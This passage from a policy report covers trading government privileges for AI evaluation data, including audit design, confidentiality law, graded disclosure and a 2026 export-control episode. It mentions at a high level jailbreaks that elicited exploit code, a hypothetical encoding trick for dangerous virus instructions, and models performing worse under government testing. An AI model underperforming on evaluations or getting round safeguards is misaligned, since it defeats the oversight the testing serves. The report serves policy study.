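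The study is small, and most of the vendors interviewed had 50 employees or fewer. A leading developer that deals with CAISI in private has less reason to fear competitors and knows its own model. But the forms show that a government gets little information if it rewards reporting without specifying what a report must contain. A better form would have fields for the test, the dataset, the number of attempts and the score of every attempt. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation, alongside independent audits, pilots and testing.

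### Privileges granted before the data is due

Accelerated drug approval in the United States is an example of giving a company a valuable privilege before it provides the required data. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a stand-in measure, such as whether tumours shrink. The company can then sell the drug, but it normally has to complete a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

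Many of these trials run late. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2022 that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. The other 174 had no trial outstanding, so companies usually complete the trials eventually. That is a much better record than that of the self-driving proving grounds.

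The data can also be disappointing when it arrives. In a 2024 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs granted from 2013 to 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer or better lives, for only 20 of them. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years.

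A company in this position has little reason to hurry, because it is already earning money and an honest trial could end its sales. The FDA can threaten to withdraw the drug, but patients may depend on it by then. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, won accelerated approval in 2011 and failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, but stayed on the market until April 2023.

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must now report their progress about every six months, and withdrawing a drug should be quicker. Approving a drug before the trial is finished is still sometimes worthwhile, because a dying patient can't wait for the results. A developer that wants a data centre site has a weaker case for getting it before it hands over test results that already exist.

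A government should therefore collect existing records before it grants any privileges, and grant more only as new data arrives. Relying on taking back a finished data centre would be especially unwise, because the local workers and customers who depend on it would suffer too.

### Checking what companies supply

Direct access to a model makes false reports riskier, since testers may discover the truth within days. But it doesn't expose omissions from a company's internal records. A model may also perform worse when the government tests it than when its developer does, as o1 probably did.

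Spot audits can cover the internal records, but they are much better at exposing repeated concealment than a single hidden incident, even a disastrous one. If a developer has 100 incident files and leaves five serious ones out of its report, an auditor who opens 20 files at random has about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the developer hides only one, the chance is 20%, which is too low to make honest reporting the developer's better option in the earlier example. The auditor would need to open at least 29 files to change that.

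The auditor also has to draw the sample from the company's raw logs, because a list the company prepares may leave out the worst cases. Staff can report problems that sampling misses. If more than 100 people at an AI developer knew of a hidden flaw, as at Cruise, a protected way for any of them to contact the government would raise p considerably.

Who chooses the auditor also matters. Dranove and Jin describe smog inspectors who pass failing cars because a reputation for leniency brings in customers, and bond-rating agencies that depend on fees from the companies they rate. Even with honest auditors, the published results will be biased if a company can hire three and publish only the most favorable report. A government could choose the auditor itself and charge the company. It could also test auditors by giving them some records with known errors and seeing who finds them, as some motor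 vehicle departments test smog inspectors by sending them anonymous cars.

Staged privileges, like the ones NHTSA can offer Zoox, keep V from running out. If a government released a $30 million privilege in three parts, each after a delivery of data, the last delivery would be the weak point, because nothing follows it. A privilege that needs regular renewal avoids this, though companies may not invest in a data centre if they could lose its power supply at each year's renewal. A government could make the building secure for the long term and require renewal only for extras, such as priority for expansion.

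None of this helps if the government tests one model and the developer releases another. During testing, the developer can give the government a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the file containing the model's weights. Changing even one number in the file would change the fingerprint, so an auditor could later check whether the developer's servers are running the same file by comparing fingerprints. The auditor needs access to those servers, because the developer could otherwise send the old fingerprint again.

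A mismatch between the tested and released weights wouldn't prove cheating, because developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run or give it more safety training after a test. Even if the weights matched, the product could still differ from what was tested, because filters and standing instructions are separate from the weights and a developer can change them in an afternoon. Testers would also need to repeat a sample of their questions on the public product and compare the answers.

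A reduced-safeguard model will never match the released version because the developer has deliberately altered it. The developer could hand over fingerprints of both versions and a record of the training steps that separate them, and an auditor could repeat some of those steps. This check is slow and expensive for a large model, so a government might save it for models near a dangerous threshold, where a developer has the most to gain from supplying a weaker version.

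## Keeping the data confidential and still using it

The checks that make evaluation data trustworthy also expose more of it. An auditor who samples a developer's raw incident logs learns how the company works, and a tester may hold a reduced-safeguard model that criminals would pay for. These risks make up much of L, the expected loss from supplying data in the participation condition. A government can lower L by promising secrecy, but the data is of little use if officials can't share any of it.

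### What developers fear

Developers have several different fears, and no single protection covers them all.

| What a developer fears | Protection that fits best | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals learn its methods | Laws against releasing commercial secrets | What officials remember if they later join a rival |
| The public reads embarrassing results | A written promise of confidentiality | Scores that government testers produce themselves |
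| Litigants or enforcement agencies use the data against it | Legal limits on use | The same facts from another source |
| Other governments get the data | Written limits on passing it on | Copies already sent abroad |
| Someone steals the model | Testing on the developer's own machines | Whatever the testers write down |

The right protection depends on the data. A bad score on a hacking test could help someone suing the developer but would teach a rival very little. A description of how a safeguard works could help a rival and an attacker. Theft of a model's weights is the worst case, because the thief can run the model without its safeguards. The developer can't recover the stolen copy, and punishing the person responsible would not undo the damage, so it is safer never to let the weights leave the developer's building.

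Sharing data between governments complicates confidentiality further, since British and American testers often work on the same models. Britain's freedom of information law also has an exemption for commercial interests, but the exemption doesn't apply when the public interest in release is stronger. A developer that relies on an American promise of confidentiality would therefore want to know whether its data will stay in America.

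### What American law protects

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone else.

Until 2019, the meaning of "confidential" depended on how the agency had got the information, according to slides from the Department of Justice. The agency could withhold information a company had volunteered if the company didn't normally release it. To withhold information the government had required, the agency generally had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to get in future. Courts tended to treat information as required if a company had to supply it to get a government benefit, so data traded for privileges would probably have faced the harder test.

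The Supreme Court abandoned that test in June 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked for the yearly food-stamp sales of individual shops. The Court ruled that the law's text didn't require competitive harm, overturning more than forty years of precedent, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. Information now qualifies as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will stay private.

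The Court didn't settle which assurances of confidentiality are sufficient, as Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4* points out. The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide* tells agencies to ask first whether the company customarily keeps the information private, and then whether the government expressly or implicitly promised to do the same. A developer can remove most of the doubt by getting that promise in writing before handing over any data.

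The Court's reasoning suits an exchange of privileges for data well. It wrote that Congress may have wanted to reassure companies about their data so that they would cooperate with federal programs (quoted in the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption). But the ruling also makes it easier to hide information whose release would hurt nobody's business. *More “Substantial Harm” Than Good* (Kirtley, Memmel and Anderson, 2020) argues for rewriting the exemption.

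Exemption 4 covers only information an agency obtained from someone else, so a score that CAISI's own testers produced may not qualify, except for parts that reveal what the developer told them. Other exemptions protect classified results and some internal drafts. None of these exemptions stops Congress from demanding the records or a court from ordering an agency to produce them in a lawsuit.

The exemption lets an agency keep a secret, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal one without legal authority. An offender can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year, though prosecutors have rarely used the law. Because the law is aimed at federal staff, an agency that brings in outside experts needs contracts that bind them to secrecy too.

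Aviation has a more tailored protection. Under Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA can designate a voluntary reporting program as protected if it finds that publishing the data would discourage companies from supplying it and that the data helps the agency with its safety work. The FAA then keeps the reports confidential, with exceptions written in advance. It can publish summaries without names to explain a rule change, and it can also disclose uncorrected hazards and pass on information for a criminal investigation.

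These exceptions make Part 193 a better model for AI than a blanket promise of secrecy. A developer would know from the start that CAISI could warn others about a danger the developer had left unfixed. Congress gave the FAA this power by statute, but it has passed no equivalent for AI evaluations. The government is keeping the confidentiality terms of the 2026 US framework secret, so developers can't compare them with Part 193.

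### How much companies shared under the 2015 cyber law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a good test of whether legal protection is enough to get companies to share. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as an internet address that hackers are using, and defensive measures against them. When companies share these with the government, the data is exempt from public records requests, the companies' liability is limited, and they don't give up legal privileges, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The law also protects them from antitrust claims and stops regulators from using the data to penalise the sender's lawful activities.

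The main government channel is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that the Department of Homeland Security started in 2016. Participants receive a stream of indicators and can add their own, but only 2 of 188 participants shared any in 2017 and 9 of 252 in 2018, according to *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), a report from the department's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG). The office's later report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), describes how the service has changed since.

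| Year | Non-federal participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The totals depend heavily on one or two participants. Most of the drop in 2022 came from one federal agency that stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns, as The Record reported. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private security platform, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. The totals are also a poor measure of quality. When the inspector general asked 17 participants about the service for the 2020 report, 11 said the indicators lacked the context needed to act on them.

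GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) is more favourable. It concludes that the law has helped information sharing, and notes that companies previously had no readily available way to share threat information with the government. The figures for the automated service also leave out what agencies and companies exchange by email and in meetings, so the law may have done more good than those figures suggest.

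Still, legal protection alone doesn't give companies a reason to share. The law lowered L, but participants received everyone else's indicators whether or not they contributed, so they gained almost nothing by sharing. The department could have turned the service into an exchange by limiting the stream to contributors, but that would have left the other companies easier to hack. The service was also poorly managed. It had no dedicated staff in 2017 and 2018, and some participants had technical trouble sending data.

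The protections have also become unreliable. They expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only for short periods. The February 2026 renewal applied retroactively, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, but a company deciding whether to share during the lapse couldn't have counted on that. The current extension runs only to 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want one that lasts until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

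A long renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, is blocking it until Congress adds a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that existing sharing hadn't changed much, but the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. An AI developer would have more reason to worry about an expiry date, because an internal test record can still embarrass it years later, while a hacker's internet address is soon out of date.

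The law might already cover some evaluation data. Its definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, which could describe a universal jailbreak. The definition would be much harder to stretch to a test showing that a model can help design a pathogen. Daniel thinks the current definitions could cover a lot of what AI needs, but wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model.

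### Why self-driving companies withhold crash data

Even with perfect legal protection, a company may not want outsiders to see its safety data. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with records of crashes and near-crashes, each from a different organisation developing self-driving technology. Half came from the traditional car industry and half from specialist firms, and three had academic ties. The interviews, held in 2023, lasted 50 to 90 minutes.

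The interviewees didn't think privacy or file size was the main obstacle to sharing data. Most of their companies already blurred faces to protect privacy, and they had ways to handle large files. They also agreed that sharing would be useful. One called it crazy that so many self-driving cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over.

The main obstacle was that the data reveals how a company works. Sandhaus and colleagues identified four things that an outsider could learn from it:

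- **What the company considers dangerous.** One interviewee's team looked for a person lying on the ground as a sign of a serious collision with a cyclist. A rival that saw which events the team had labelled could copy the idea.
- **How it builds its system.** The format and labels of the data hint at the design of the sensors and software, including prototypes that the company hasn't announced.
- **Where its cars fail.** Engineers collect the images that the software got wrong and add similar ones to its training data, so the collection is a list of the system's weaknesses.
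- **Who might be liable.** Records can show that a driver was on the phone or breaking the law just before a crash.

Companies also spend a lot of money turning recordings into useful data. One had 600 to 700 people in the United States labelling its data. The interviewees thought this work made the data their companies' property, even though they saw road safety as a public good.

The interviewees may have overestimated what their rivals could learn. One said that everybody thinks they have a unique advantage and that most of them must be wrong. None reported using outside crash data in their design work, so they had little experience of how useful another company's records would be. The researchers also found interviewees through personal contacts, which may have favoured people who were willing to talk. The study covers only Western companies. For an exchange, though, a company's belief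 that its data is valuable matters as much as the data's actual value.

AI safety data has the same problem. A developer's failed tests show which dangers it looks for and how, and the fixes show how it trains its models. A competitor could even train its own model on a transcript of another model's reasoning. Removing the company's name doesn't help much, because the content is what's valuable.

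### What secrecy costs

Secrecy also disadvantages everyone outside the arrangement, because they can't check the data. Reed and colleagues could compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts only because Google DeepMind had published the model's scores. When data is unpublished, other companies and their customers miss any warning in it, and voters can't use it to judge whether officials reacted sensibly to what they knew. Secrecy meant to protect a company can therefore end up protecting the government from criticism.

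In a hypothetical case, developer A discovers that encoding a question in a particular way makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Developer A reports the flaw to CAISI and fixes its own model. Models from developers B, C and D have the same flaw, and D has no agreement with CAISI.

Under strict secrecy, CAISI can use A's report only to help A. It might find the flaw in B's and C's models through its own tests, but it can't tell its testers where to look, and it has no special access to D's models. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each week of finding the flaw themselves. After 12 weeks, the chance that they have found it is 46%, and three of the four developers may still be exposed. If someone then misuses D's model, CAISI will have known about the flaw for months.

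Under graded release, A and CAISI agree in advance on who will learn what, and when.

| Time after A's report | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | B, C, D and other developers that could be affected | How the encoding works and how to test for it, without A's name |
| 30 days | Business customers and allied governments | Which products need an update |
| 90 days | The public | What kind of flaw it was, how many developers had it and how long they took to fix it |
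| 1 year | Researchers | The full method, if it no longer works on any available model |

Each stage adds some risk of a leak. If every recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the method, the chance that it gets out is about 10% with five developers and 64% with 50 organisations. It therefore makes sense to give the method first to the few companies that can fix the flaw, and to give customers only a list of affected products. If one of the vulnerable models is open, the last stage may never come, because old copies will stay in use.

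Graded release also puts A at a disadvantage. A spent money finding the flaw, while its rivals benefit for free and may guess who found it. A privilege could compensate A for this. The original agreement should set the release dates, because once A has a real flaw to report, it will have good reasons to ask for a little more time.

### Ways to share without exposing everything

An independent body could hold the data so that officials see only what they need. NASA does this for pilots' reports, and the nonprofit MITRE runs ASIAS, the airlines' shared database, for the FAA. This arrangement reassures companies, but it can also keep the data from the people who should act on it, as happened with ASIAS and the FAA's inspectors. An independent holder of AI data would need a duty to tell the government about serious dangers. It would also need its own legal protection, since a court can demand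 records from a nonprofit too.

Universities could play this role, and several people in the self-driving study preferred sharing with academics, who would improve a company's reputation without competing with it. Sandhaus and colleagues want academics to refuse any deal that doesn't let them publish enough data for others to repeat the work. This would solve the problem of checking, but many developers would probably refuse those terms too. They might be more likely to agree if the university published its methods and a limited dataset, and let other researchers examine the rest on its premises.

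Pooling reports does little to protect confidentiality when there are so few leading developers. If three companies report 40 incidents in total, the one that reported 12 knows its two rivals had 28 between them. If only two companies report, each can work out the other's number. A pool also hides very little if most of it comes from one company, as with the cyber indicators in 2024. A government could instead publish broad ranges, or describe a type of failure once at least three developers have reported it, which would be enough to warn others but not to compare companies.

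Delaying publication is simpler and suits commercial secrets well. A test score may be sensitive before a launch but matter much less a year later, when the company has replaced the model. Delay works less well for attack methods, since some keep working for years, and it doesn't help anyone who needs a warning now. The length of the delay should be fixed, so that neither the developer nor an embarrassed official can extend it indefinitely.

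Testing on the developer's own machines protects the model best, because testers can send questions and read answers without holding the weights. But the developer may see the questions, some of which may be classified, and could train the model to do well on them. One of the self-driving interviewees described "secure enclaves", protected computing environments in which a company can use another's data without seeing or copying it. In principle, a government could run its tests in one, so that the developer never saw the questions and the government never got the weights. Evaluators would still need to confirm that the enclave contained the right model, and some tests of the model's internal activity need more access than an enclave might allow.

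None of these methods addresses the fear that a regulator will use the data against the company that supplied it. To address that fear, a government can bar enforcement staff from seeing the data or from using it as evidence. A promise from CAISI would also have to bind the security agencies that see its findings and the Commerce Department staff who enforce export controls.

The bar on sharing reports with enforcement staff can't be absolute, because officials who learned of a continuing danger would be unable to act on it. Part 193's exception for uncorrected hazards offers a workable rule. CAISI could pass a developer's report to enforcement staff only if the developer didn't fix the flaw within an agreed time.

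## Whether taking part is voluntary, and whom the terms favour

The confidentiality terms of the 2026 US framework are in a document that only the government and selected companies have seen. Taking part is officially voluntary. But ten days after President Trump signed the order behind the framework, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which presumably made other developers warier of refusing the government.

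### Offers, threats and baselines

A company that declines a genuine offer ends up no worse off than if the government had never asked. If the company fears retaliation for declining, even a polite request can be a threat.

Suppose sharing data would cost a developer $5 million, counting both C and L from the participation condition, and bring it goodwill worth $2 million. The developer would refuse. Now suppose it sees a 10% chance that officials will respond to a refusal by blocking a product, which would cost it $200 million. Refusing now has an expected cost of $20 million, so the developer joins at a net loss of $3 million. The government gets the data without granting anything. This works even if officials never meant to punish anyone, because the developer only has to believe that they might.

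People can disagree about the baseline, though. A restaurant loses money when a failed hygiene inspection closes it, but it had no right to serve contaminated food. If a model is dangerous and the government has legal power to stop its sale, telling the developer to fix or withdraw it is ordinary enforcement. Whether the events of June 2026 were coercive therefore depends partly on how dangerous Anthropic's model was and on whether the Commerce Department had the authority it used.

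### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In May, Trump nearly signed a version of the order with a 90-day review window. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says the White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, phoned the president. Sacks reportedly told him of a worry in the industry that voluntary review could become licensing. Trump signed the order on 2 June, with the window cut to 30 days.

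Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has these main provisions:

- **A classified test.** The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as covered frontier models. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".
- **Early access.** Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
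- **Confidentiality.** Access is subject to requirements on secrecy, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use, but the order does not specify them.
- **Early users.** Developers and the government jointly select the trusted partners, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
- **No licence.** Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

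The 30 days end with a release to trusted partners, not to the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define these partners or limit how long they can have a model to themselves. A developer that takes part could therefore wait much longer than 30 days before selling its model to everyone.

The order promises developers very little in return. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that they may get closer collaboration on security, but may also face more probing questions about training data and red-teaming results. The order creates no right that a developer could enforce in court, so if officials misuse a model, the company that handed it over has to rely on other laws or a separate agreement. An analysis on Mondaq concluded that participation might still be close to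 mandatory in practice, because a company that declined would risk national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

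The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic had refused. He described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic countered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same exploit.

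Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but it named the models it compared, so others can repeat the test. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If other models had the same flaw, the government had a good reason to warn every developer, but a weaker reason to withdraw one company's products. Officials could fairly reply that Fable 5's safeguards held back far greater abilities, so any way round them was more worrying.

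The legal basis was doubtful too. Rozenshtein found it at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical after Bloomberg published the letter. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreigners. Someone who uses a model over the internet also never receives the model itself, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued on these grounds on 23 June.

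On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

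In the same announcement, Anthropic made commitments that went well beyond fixing the flaw. It promised to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, provide staff to work alongside evaluators, quickly report significant jailbreaks, and supply "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

Anthropic was selling both models on 11 June, so the government later gave back only what it had taken away. That makes the episode look like a threat. But Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it presents the commitments as a continuation of that work, not as a condition for lifting the controls. Requiring the classifier would have been reasonable in any case, because it dealt with the problem that officials had raised. Requiring a gift of computing power would be much harder to justify.

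### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI didn't want such a process to become permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day.

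Nobody ordered OpenAI to accept the delay, which lasted about two weeks. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models after reportedly refusing a similar request, so refusing would have seemed much riskier than it had in May. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request as a sign that the June intervention was an industry-wide policy rather than just a quarrel with Anthropic.

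On that reading, the policy is less vindictive but also less voluntary. If the government had singled out Anthropic, other developers could have more confidently declined to take part.

### The secret framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. An official said the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

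Some terms leaked the next day, when officials went through the framework with companies. According to Axios's sources in *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national-security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either criterion. Testers would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models, which would avoid the problem testers had with the early version of o1.

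Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) accuses the government of deciding "which models may be released, when, and to whom" almost entirely in secret. The government soon produced 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly".

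The group then narrowed its request to a few key documents. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index of what it withheld:

| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
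|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, another statute, internal advice |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, covering legal authority | 7 pages | Internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, another statute, commercial secrets |

The government now claims a national-security exemption for a document that its own official had seemed to describe as unclassified. The other statute it cites is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is about companies' threat reports. Applying that law to the government's own rules is a stretch, though the framework may contain some information from companies.

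The messages to companies began on 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished. Officials were therefore approving early users, apparently from customer lists that the developers had supplied, before there were any agreed rules.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unless some privilege depends on signing, the Accord is a promise rather than an exchange. Signing may have earned the companies goodwill, which mattered more after June because a company on good terms with the White House could reasonably hope for a phone call instead of an export-control letter. But goodwill is harder to plan around than a lease or a permit.

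### Licensing or cooperation

Critics of these arrangements come from both the left and the right. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has built a licensing system without authority from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the right, and adds that nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company must do to get approval. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* warns that the government could use any newly found vulnerability as a reason to switch off a model.

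Officials describe the same events as cooperation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also called the outcome constructive. The cooperation produced a stronger safeguard and a first attempt at a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would help officials respond more consistently.

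Executives don't necessarily object to government power over releases. Shortly before the June order to withdraw the models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. But he wanted third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. After the controls ended, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all leading developers.

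Before any of this happened, Frazier and Rozenshtein made the best case for a voluntary process. They argued that the government would seek access to models anyway, and that without an agreed process it would do so through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. This is a good argument for having rules, but it supports published rules more than secret ones.

The critics have the stronger case about June and July. A developer couldn't sell its model until officials agreed, and Lutnick himself used the word "approve". The period since August is harder to judge. The best evidence that the framework is voluntary would be a leading developer that declined the review, released its model and suffered no harm. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened, because the government hasn't published a list of participants.

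### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Government contracts can put pressure on a company even in unrelated negotiations. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The department designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work during the dispute.

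It is normal for a buyer to turn away a supplier that won't accept its terms. If the department had bought from OpenAI instead, Anthropic would have lost a contract it wasn't entitled to. The designation was more like a threat because, besides ending a deal, it marked Anthropic as a security danger, which could discourage other government suppliers from using its products.

The dispute concerned how the military could use the models, not evaluation data, but it changed how people saw the export controls that followed. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, celebrated those controls as proof that the department had been right to throw Anthropic out. A company that gets such a reaction from one agency will find it hard to believe another agency's assurance that a testing program is separate.

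Bove writes that Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts, and it was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would have worried that the government might switch off its main product again. The contracts and the share sale both gave Anthropic reasons to agree to things it might otherwise have refused. A developer with few federal customers and no plans to raise money would have found it easier to say no.

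A government could reduce this pressure by stating in writing that a refusal won't affect contracts, as Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind does for competitive bids. The promise would be more credible if the testers didn't tell purchasing officials who had declined.

### Legal limits on conditions

Under American law, a government generally can't require someone to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even if it could have refused the benefit altogether. Lawyers call this the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, and courts don't apply it very consistently.

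The most relevant precedent concerns pesticides. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose some of the company's safety data and use it when considering rivals' products. The Supreme Court accepted that the data could be property, but ruled that a company that knowingly accepts such terms in return for permission to sell its product generally can't complain that the government has taken its data. The exception was data that Monsanto had submitted under an express legal promise of confidentiality. A government can therefore ask for evaluation data in return for a privilege if it states the terms first and keeps to them.

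The Court set a limit on this reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Officials had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and argued that growers who disliked this could sell their grapes for juice or wine. The Court answered that selling ordinary produce, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, isn't a special benefit that the government can withhold. Selling a model that can break into a bank's computers is arguably more like selling pesticides than selling raisins, but Congress requires pesticides to be registered and has passed no such law for AI models.

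Courts apply a stricter rule to building permits. Under *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) and *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), an authority that asks a landowner to give up property in exchange for a permit must show that the demand is connected to the building's effects and roughly proportionate to them. A city could probably ask a data centre's developer to pay for a substation the building needs. It would have more trouble showing that a demand for a model's hacking scores is connected to the building's effects, though the rule may not cover demands for data. A government that leases its own land has more freedom because it is acting as a landlord.

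Conditions on speech are riskier still. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive money for fighting HIV, because this controlled their speech outside the funded program. An agency can decide how the chatbot it buys should behave, but it would struggle to defend a contract that depended on the political views expressed in the public chatbot's answers. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include protections for speech, even though it's unclear whether weights count as speech.

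These rights help only companies that are willing to sue. OpenAI got its approval in about two weeks. A lawsuit would have taken much longer and annoyed the officials OpenAI needed. Secret terms also make a challenge harder, because a company can't easily show that terms it hasn't seen are unlawful.

### Large companies, small companies and open models

The companies that know most about the framework are the largest ones.

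| Group | What it has seen | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | A draft, on which they commented | Covered, with some influence over the terms |
| Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | The framework's details | Covered if their closed models are advanced enough |
| Smaller developers | Mostly nothing, though some attended the August meeting | Probably outside for now |
| Developers of open models | Mostly nothing | Excluded |

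*The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* (AI Now Institute) and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) name the larger companies. It makes sense to consult them first, since they build the models that worry the government most. But a smaller company whose next model might pass the threshold can't prepare for a review it hasn't read about, and may find out late that it needs secure storage, extra staff or another month before launch. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (The Next Web, 2026) calls this an advantage for incumbents.

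More than 25 organisations, including the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish the framework in September. The Next Web points out that secrecy has a reasonable purpose, because attackers could use a published framework to learn what testers don't check. But the government could keep its test questions classified and still publish the timetable, the confidentiality terms and the rules for choosing early users.

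Excluding open models has mixed effects. Their developers avoid a delay, which gives them an advantage over companies that wait for approval, and small research groups avoid a process designed for large firms. But these developers may miss the government's help in finding flaws before release. That help would be especially useful for open models because developers can't recall them once they are released. The government could offer these developers an optional test without making them wait for permission.

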